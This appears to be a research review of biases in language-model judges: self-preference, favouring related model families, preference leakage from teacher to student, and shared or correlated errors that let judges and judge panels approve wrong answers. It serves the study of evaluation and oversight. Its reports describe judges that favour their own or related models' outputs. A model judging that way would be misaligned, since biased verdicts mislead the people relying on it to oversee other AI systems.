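A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, so it can also measure how predictable someone else's text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

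perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t*, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and 4 if every token had a probability of 1/4. Text with low perplexity is familiar to the model.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges rate text higher when its perplexity is low for them, whoever wrote it. Self-preference would then be a side effect, since a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

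They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people preferred the first answer in each group. They compared the judge with people because predictable, low-perplexity text may be better. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, these four judges' preferences changed little when they had written one of the answers themselves.

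But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they could not test the account on the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study.

Later results suggest that familiarity only partly explains these preferences. In their study of fixed criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, judges still passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. For medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different languages. Its choices correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4), and it still favoured English over Chinese when that difference was held fixed.

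The weakest support for a preference for familiar wording comes from a study of short stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through several stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable, by 24% to 25% for Zephyr on the paper's measure, but hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. Of the seven judges, only the untrained OLMo-2 clearly preferred the more predictable story when asked which was better. The test used ten writing prompts, so it could have missed a small effect.

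For a judge of answers about images, perplexity also depends on both wording and content. "The meter reads 740.15" and "740.15 is the figure on the dial" give the same reading, so a judge that prefers the first because it is more predictable is responding to wording. But "10:10" is a predictable answer to a question about a clock because of the time it states. A preference for predictable text is largely the language prior when the answer is bare, but has much more to do with style when the answer is a long description.

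### Family preference between text models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' preference for models from their own family, using four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families on 194 everyday prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own output.

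To measure self-preference, Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate family fixed and compared how much different judges supported its answers. A simpler measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families' answers. That measure gave Qwen a strong bias of 16.0 points and Yi none (−0.4 points), but it mostly reflected quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The table gives the support each family's answers received, with a tie counting as half a win.

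| Candidate family | From its own family's judge (%) | From the other three judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four model families did better with a judge from their own family, by 6.7 points on average. On the pairs where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family effect. However, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, which the study counted as ties. Removing the Qwen judge from the panel also reduces the average effect to 3.7 points.

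The same experiment gives the likelihood account its best recent support. Judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, but did not disappear. They warn that the 61% is not the share of the effect caused by perplexity, because something else could make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

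Other studies find that some judges favour models from their own family and others do not. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Pombal and colleagues found the most extreme case in code, where GPT-5 wrongly passed failing answers by the related model GPT-oss-120B nearly 12 times as often as failing answers by unrelated models. The same ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.70 for the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Claude judges. Some of GPT-5's excess may come from the two models making the same mistakes rather than from GPT-5 favouring a related model's style.

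In a smaller comparison from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations written by models from four makers. Neither judge consistently preferred explanations from its own model family.

Judges may favor models similar to themselves even when the models come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this relationship remained after controlling for the models' accuracy.

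### Preference leakage

Models can also become related through training data. Many developers train models on text written by a stronger model, and the student may pick up its teacher's habits. If the teacher then acts as judge, it may favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. To test it, they had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

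The preference leakage score compares the win rate a teacher gives its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini gives its own student the remaining 60%, which is also 20% above average, so the score for the pair is 20%.

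With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. Both large scores involve Gemini, but one can't tell from the score which judge is biased. As the example shows, when every win for one student is a loss for the other, both teachers' shares of the disagreement are equal in points, regardless of which teacher caused it.

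Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data:

| Relation of the data generator to the judge | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The second row shows that a preference can pass through two generations of student models with little loss. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

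Li and colleagues found no sign that the teachers knowingly favoured their students. The teachers did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own student's answers. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers evidently carried traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% if the rewrite removed the original style, 9.8% if it removed the original format, and 11.2% if it changed only the wording.

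Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. This is somewhat reassuring for judging meter readings, but not for judging descriptions of a photograph, where a model has more freedom in how it writes.

*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges fine-tuned on the verdicts and comments of a stronger "teacher" model ranked that model's answers too highly. A text-only judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts may therefore favour GPT-4's answers, even though the two have different base models and developers.

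### Twelve vision-language models score one another

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such preferences among models that see images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. The same 12 models, all perceiving judges, then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

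Average scores can't be compared directly, because some judges are lenient and some models write better captions. Koyama and colleagues therefore arranged the averages in a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in leniency. They then standardised each row the same way, which removes differences in caption quality.

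An invented example with three models shows the effect. Each cell gives the average score, the value after the column step, and the value after the row step.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's captions | 90 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 70 → 0.71 → −1.41 | 60 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| B's captions | 80 → 0.00 → 0.22 | 70 → 0.71 → 1.10 | 30 → −1.22 → −1.32 |
| C's captions | 70 → −1.22 → −0.55 | 40 → −1.41 → −0.85 | 45 → 0.00 → 1.40 |

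Judge C gives its own captions 45, and judge A gives them 70. But C is strict, and it ranks its own captions second, while the other two judges rank them last. After both steps, C has the highest score for itself, 1.40.

After the column step, the three judges nearly agree about A's captions, with values from 0.71 to 1.22, but the row step stretches this small difference until it is as wide as those in the other rows. A final score therefore shows how one judge's opinion of a model compares with the other judges' opinions, but not by how many points the judge favours that model. With 12 judges, no final score can exceed √11, or about 3.3.

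All 12 models had a positive self-preference score, both with and without reference captions. The table gives the results without references. Its last column covers an ensemble of judges that Koyama and colleagues built to reduce the bias.

| Model | Backbone | Score for itself | Ensemble's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | DeepSeekMoE-27B | 2.00 | 0.67 |
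| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Phi-3-Mini | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 3 | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Vicuna-7B | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Eagle2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.05 | 0.01 |
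| Molmo-7B-D | Qwen2-7B | 0.86 | −0.26 |

InternVL's 3.03 is close to the maximum, so InternVL itself accounted for almost all of the judges' differences over its captions. Reference captions did not reliably help, since they lowered DeepSeek-VL2's score for itself from 2.00 to 1.33 but raised Gemini's from 1.84 to 2.64.

Four of the models have Qwen backbones, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. This is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. A better test is to compare all 495 groups of four that can be formed from the 12 models. The Qwen group had the second-highest number of positive scores, which is unusual, but the group with the most must have included at least one model without a Qwen backbone.

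LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT has a smaller Vicuna backbone, but LLaVA-OneVision has a Qwen one, so a shared backbone doesn't explain both of these preferences either. Koyama and colleagues point instead to reused parts and data. LLaVA-NeXT reused some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the layer that connects its image encoder to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision trained on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT, which resembles preference leakage. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different makers. The reason can't be determined because details of GPT-4o are undisclosed.

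### What the ensemble achieved

Koyama and colleagues' ensemble combines the scores of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2, using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. GPT-4o's score for itself was 1.08, while the ensemble's score for GPT-4o was 0.23. The ensemble's agreement with people, measured by a rank correlation multiplied by 100, was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one caption benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and lower on another (59.0 against 61.5).

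Part of the improvement follows from how the final scores are calculated. They measure how far a judge departs from the other judges, and a combination of judges will naturally lie closer to their average. Koyama and colleagues also selected this combination because its score was the closest to zero among those they tried. A preference shared by all 12 judges would not show up in these scores.

In Pombal and colleagues' code tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, which is still a large excess. Across almost 2,500 possible panels, judge accuracy predicted low self-preference on code no better than family diversity did, and panels of more accurate judges had members with more self-preference on average. Accurate judges can therefore still be biased, and a diverse panel is useful because its members' biases may cancel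 out.

### From perceiving judges to text-only judges

Koyama and colleagues studied only captions and only judges that could see the images, and their experiment did not isolate the causes of the preferences. Some of those causes would not affect a text-only judge. In one example, Gemini described stacked wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges gave the caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have favored its own wording, or it may have misread the photograph again. A text-only judge with the same backbone could have the same preference for the wording, but it could not repeat the visual error because it would not see the photograph.

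There is some reason to expect a vision-language model to share its backbone's preferences in wording. Zou and colleagues found that removing the image barely lowered the performance of their vision-language judges, so those judges must have relied heavily on the text already. But training with images changes a backbone. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA did worse than its backbone, Vicuna, on general-knowledge and science questions with no images.

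Even a modest preference for related models could affect a text-only judge's choices, because the text often gives it little other reason to prefer one answer. Awuni and colleagues measured an effect of about 0.3 on the log-odds scale. If that effect also held here, and nothing else in the text favoured either candidate, the judge would choose the related model's answer 57% of the time instead of 50%. If the text already gave that answer an 88% chance of being chosen, the preference would raise the chance only to 91%.

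This preference does not necessarily make the judge less accurate. When the text contains no evidence about which answer is right, a judge that picks the related model's answer 57% of the time does as well as a coin toss if that model is right in half the disagreements. If the related model is right in only 37% of them, as the weaker model was in the earlier worked example, accuracy falls from 50% to about 48%. Accuracy falls further when the preference leads the judge to ignore evidence it does have, such as the other model's better record.

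### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a text-only judge favours candidates from vision-language models that share its backbone. In the closest study, *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025), text-only judges from Mistral, Llama and Qwen graded the answers of vision-language models. The judges agreed almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), so any preference for related models could have had little effect on these grades. But the judges were marking factual answers as correct or incorrect, and did not have to choose between two conflicting readings.

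The models in Koyama and colleagues' study would be enough for a direct test. Eagle2-9B, InternVL2.5-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B have three different backbones, and each backbone also exists as a separate language model that can act as a text-only judge. Each judge would compare the three models' answers in pairs and in both orders, on questions where the answers differ and the correct one is known. For each candidate model *c*, the family preference would be

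share of wins from the judge with *c*'s backbone − average share from the other two judges

Awuni and colleagues used this comparison, which cancels out differences in the candidates' quality. Making the comparison separately for the items that *c* got wrong would show how often the preference leads to a wrong verdict. Reliably detecting a seven-point effect would take roughly 800 disagreements per comparison, or fewer if the judges' verdicts are correlated.

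Running the test with three versions of the candidate answers would help to identify the cause of the preference. The judges would first receive full sentences, then the same answers reworded by an unrelated model, and finally the readings alone. If the preference disappeared after rewording, it would have come from familiar phrasing. If it persisted with bare readings such as 740.15 and 746.15, wording could not explain it, and a more likely cause would be that the judge and the related model assign high probability to the same answers.

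## Shared errors between judge and candidates

A judge that favours no model can still approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a photograph shows a map of Australia, the question asks for the country's capital, and the candidate answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". A text-only judge can infer the country from the two names. But if it wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital, it will choose "Sydney", whichever model wrote it.

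Self-preference and family preference depend on who wrote an answer, so researchers can expose them by substituting an equally bad answer from another model. A shared error remains after this substitution, and after rewording the answer or hiding its author's name, because the judge is responding to what the answer states.

### When the judge's answers serve as the key

Imagine a judge that answers every question itself and marks a candidate right whenever the two answers match. The candidate model then gets credit both when it and the judge are right and when they make the same mistake:

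score = *P*(both right) + *P*(both make the same mistake)

Its true accuracy is *P*(both right) + *P*(only the candidate model right), so

score − accuracy = *P*(same mistake) − *P*(only the candidate model right)

The judge overrates a model that repeats its mistakes and underrates one that is right where the judge is wrong.

Say the judge is right on 80% of questions, the candidate model is right on 60%, and each question has four options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. There are three wrong options, so a third of those joint errors coincide by chance. Now suppose instead that both are right on 55% of questions, and that they give the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors. Neither model has become more accurate, but the score changes considerably:

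| Outcome | Independent errors (%) | Shared errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Only the judge right | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Only the candidate model right | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Candidate model's score | 50.7 | 64.0 |

Shared errors can reverse a ranking. A second candidate model that is right on 70% of questions, with errors independent of the judge's, would score 58%. The judge would place it six points below the model with shared errors, although it is ten points more accurate.

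When a judge chooses between two candidates and only one is right, a shared error is worse than ignorance because it raises *w* in the earlier formula for the judge's accuracy, 1/2 + (*p* − *w*)/2.

Real judges don't follow their own answers so strictly, as the park example showed, so the calculation describes a limiting case.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of the question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

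When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models. Random wrong choices would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even with company and architecture held fixed. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

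Llama 3.2 90B Vision is a vision-language model built on a Llama language model. When it and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B both erred on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The questions contained no images, so this figure reflects the models' knowledge and reasoning rather than their ability to interpret images. A text-only judge related to a candidate model in this way would probably repeat nearly all of the candidate's factual mistakes. Choosing a judge with no known relation to the candidate doesn't rule out shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

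Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated more accurate ones. The equation above predicts both effects. A weaker model is rarely right where the judge is wrong, so the mistakes it shares with the judge, which count as correct, raise its score above its true accuracy. A stronger model is right more often in those cases, but its correct answers are marked wrong, which lowers its score.

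To compare pairs of models with different accuracies, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κₚ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is the agreement between two independent models that have the same accuracies as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from independent models, and 1 is the maximum. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. This suits judging, because a candidate's wrong answer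 misleads the judge only if it matches the judge's own.

If the models in the table above put all their probability on one option, *c*_obs is the 64.0% score and *c*_exp is the 50.7% score. CAPA is then (0.640 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507), or 0.27.

The same study gives an example of such a reversed ranking. Qwen2.5-72B, marking free-text answers without reference answers, passed 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. Some of this discrepancy between the rankings may reflect the judge's preference for its own model family, since it read full answers and not just the chosen options.

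### Panels of judges

Taking a vote among several judges helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

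For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give 9/4.13, or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

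On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by voting independently. On two further inference datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's typical errors, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

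Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some items in this test had no clear answer. When judges all chose a reasonable minority reading, it counted as a shared error. But the panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired answers from which judges pick the better one, so ambiguous inference items can't fully explain the shared errors.

Effective votes measure how unrelated the judges' errors are, not how accurate the judges are. If Kohli added a coin toss to the panel as a tenth judge, its errors would not correlate with any other judge's. The average correlation would fall to 0.31 and the effective votes would rise from 2.18 to 2.62, although the coin adds no information about which answer is correct. A text-only judge choosing between 740.15 and 746.15 is also just guessing, so its independence alone is no reason to count its vote.

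*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in judges that compare answers. Five open models, each with two kinds of prompt, made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which reduced the ten judges to about 3.5 effective votes. Three frontier judges from different makers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on RewardBench, but their error correlation was 0.56, which reduced them to 1.4 effective votes.

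The majority vote of those three judges was still right more often than that of a more varied panel of 11 frontier and open models with 3.8 effective votes, at 93.3% against 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the varied panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Diversity helps when the added judges are good enough, but one can't tell in advance from the correlation alone whether it will help.

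Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

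A different type of judge may not help either. Decision models are classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them with language-model judges on nine sets of human-rated texts. Where one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. On some of these sets, nearly all the judges gave lower ratings than people did, so the judges may have applied the scale differently from the human raters rather than misunderstood the same texts.

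Panels of judges that receive the input have similar problems. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had several video models score answers about videos and gave their reviews to GPT-4o for a final verdict. Adding the reviews did not necessarily make the verdict more accurate, because some of the judges were unreliable. One of them, Video-LLaVA, gave close to 4 out of 5 in nearly every category of video. Liu and Zhang used a debate between text-only models as their standard, and these models scored much more strictly. But they had reference answers, so we can infer little from their strictness about text-only judges without references.

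### Wrong images that another model chose

Judges may share errors most on answers that another model has already selected. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied this with generated images. For each of 398 prompts, an image generator produced 16 images and a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked the one that seemed to match the prompt best. People then marked each pick as correct or wrong. For comparison, they also marked one unselected image per prompt from a further-trained version of the generator.

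Bhatnagar had several automatic judges assess the same images. The table shows the percentage of wrong images that each judge passed, for each of two rounds of human checks.

| Judge | Its language model | Wrong images the picker chose | Wrong unselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 34.7 / 40.9 | 18.8 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3 | 33.1 / 35.7 | 14.6 / 7.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | Llama 3.1 | 32.2 / 35.7 | 17.7 / 10.1 |
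| Object detector with fixed rules | None | 13.6 / 16.5 | 9.4 / 6.7 |

The picker's language model is also a Qwen3 model, so the two Qwen judges are related to it. They passed about a third or more of its wrong picks, but far fewer of the wrong images it did not pick. Idefics3, whose language model is from another family, passed nearly as many of the wrong picks. Using a larger judge hardly helped. The object detector passed far fewer wrong picks, but it was stricter in general and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

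The gap is probably due to how the images were selected. The picker chose each image over 15 others, so the errors in the chosen images tend to be ones that a vision-language model overlooks. The two generators also differ, which may account for part of the gap. All these judges were given the images, so the experiment doesn't show what a text-only judge would do. But candidate answers go through a similar selection, because a model usually writes the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and its errors therefore tend to be ones that similar models also accept as correct.

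### A prior shared with the model that did not look

A vision-language model that fails to use the image falls back on its language prior, and a text-only judge with the same prior will favour its answer. The clock that showed 2:50 is an example of this kind of shared error.

There is good evidence that models fall back on the expected answer. For *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon, with four-option questions for which the expected answer is wrong. In an introductory example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models answered 114.

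Ma and colleagues put each question to 24 models, first without the image and then with it. For each model, they dropped the few questions it got right without the image and counted how often it repeated its wrong answer when given the image. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time, and the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters, did so 72% of the time. The rate fell substantially with size in every model family they tested, although they write that scale does not solve the problem. Asking one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reason step by step raised its rate from 43% to 48%.

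When a model in the study got one of these questions wrong with the image, it usually repeated the answer it had given without the image. GPT-5.5 answered 30% of the questions wrongly with the image. On 26% of the questions it repeated its earlier wrong answer, and these repeated answers make up 87% of its mistakes. The share is between 81% and 95% for every model.

Different models also tend to ignore the same images. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much a model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, these probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the items. Zhang then ranked the items by how much the blur affected each model. The rankings correlated at 0.51 on average between models from the same family and 0.37 between models from different families.

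A model that ignores the blurred part of an image may still answer correctly. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of items where blurring affected it least and zero on the fifth where blurring affected it most. On another benchmark, the error rate was lower where blurring affected it least (15%) than where blurring affected it most (25%). But Zhang also shows six items that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, and on which blurring the relevant object barely affected them.

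It is less certain that different models share the same priors. Ma and colleagues compared the answers six models gave without images and found agreement below 80%, which they present as a reason not to assume that all models have the same prior. Agreement near that level would still be a serious problem for a judge.

The last step, from a shared prior to a wrong verdict, is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested whether text-only judges favour the candidate whose model ignored the image. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be in disagreements where one model has read an unusual image correctly and the other has answered from its prior. If the judge's own prior matches the wrong answer 75% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, and the judge follows that prior whenever it matches either answer, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 1/2 + (0.05 − 0.75)/2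 = 15% in these cases.

If the same judge is right on 70% of all other disagreements, its overall accuracy falls below chance once the unusual images make up more than about 36% of the disagreement set. They could easily be more common there than in ordinary use, because such images tend to end up in the disagreement set.

Researchers could use questions like those of Ma and colleagues to test directly whether a text-only judge favors wrong answers that fit the prior. They would select questions where one model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image and another reads the image correctly, then ask the judge to choose between the two answers. They would then repeat the comparison, replacing the wrong answer with a different wrong option that no model had given without the image. If the judge chose the original wrong answer more often than the replacement, the likely cause would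 be that answer's fit with the prior.

### Errors that a text-only judge cannot share

The best argument for a text-only judge is that it cannot misread a photograph it never sees. If glare on the glass of a water meter makes a 0 look like a 6, several vision-language models may all read 746.15. A judge that sees the photograph may make the same mistake, and its agreement will look like confirmation.

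Models that see images share many errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The 17 models amounted to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

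Giving each family a single vote corrected the answers to about a quarter of those questions on the benchmark that Bugaud examined most closely. It also lost 1.5 points on the easy questions, which are far more numerous, and this roughly cancelled the gain. By contrast, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations on MMMU between models with different architectures. Bugaud's correlations partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, because every model scores lower where human annotators disagree about the answer.

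A text-only judge's advantage from not sharing these errors depends on where they arise. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined why two vision-language models made mistakes about object attributes such as colour, material and shape. They trained small classifiers to detect whether a model's internal activity contained the information needed for the right answer. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70% of a Qwen model's, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%.

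So in most of these errors, the models had registered the image but still answered wrongly. One plausible explanation is that they answered from their priors, although Veikherman and colleagues do not show this. A text-only judge could share errors of that kind. The argument that a text-only judge is independent is strongest for failures of perception, such as those caused by glare, blur or background noise in a recording.

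A text-only judge's errors are most independent of the candidate models' errors where the judge is least useful. With the two meter readings, for example, its errors are unrelated to theirs only because it is guessing. A judge is useful when its errors are largely unrelated to the candidate models' and it is right more often than not when they disagree.

### Calibrating each judge with each candidate model

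If two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that enough disagreements can prove that the two don't both meet a given standard. In an example with 25 comparisons, the number of times two judges gave each verdict was enough to rule out that both were more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. But no check of this kind can show that judges who agree are correct, which requires items with known answers.

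Kim and colleagues recommend using such items to measure the errors each judge shares with each model it judges. A judge may reliably catch one model's mistakes but miss another's, and a single accuracy figure for the judge would hide this difference.

For a text-only judge, the labelled items should come from the disagreement set. Take two candidate models, A and B, and keep the disagreements where one of them is right. Let π be the share on which A is right, *h* the share of A's right answers that the judge picks, and *f* the share of A's wrong answers that it picks. When the judge picks A, the probability that A is right is

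π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose A is right in 60% of the disagreements and the judge picks 80% of A's right answers. If the judge also picks 30% of A's wrong answers, A is right 80% of the time when the judge picks it and 30% when the judge rejects it, so the verdict is worth following. If the judge instead picks 75% of A's wrong answers, A is right 62% of the time when picked and 55% when rejected. A's answer is then the better choice even when the judge rejects it, so always taking A's answer is more accurate than following the judge.

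The value of *f* will be high whether the judge shares A's errors, favours A's style or prefers long answers. One doesn't need to know which of these is the cause to decide whether to trust the verdict, but the cause matters when trying to fix the problem. Rewording the candidates' answers may reduce the effect of a preference for style, but it won't correct a false belief that the judge shares with A.

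The number of labels needed is manageable but not trivial. Estimating *f* to within about ten percentage points takes nearly 100 items on which A is wrong. If A is wrong in 40% of the disagreements, that requires about 240 disagreements. If the models disagree on 38% of questions, as in the earlier worked example, they have to answer more than 600 questions to produce 240 disagreements, and someone has to find the right answer to each of those 240. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per task to choose between voting methods for a panel. On eight sets of factual claims, they chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so labels may only confirm the plain method.

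Evaluators can use a judge's verdicts, corrected with some true labels, to estimate a model's accuracy. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model. A text-only judge asked about a photograph nearly always meets that condition.

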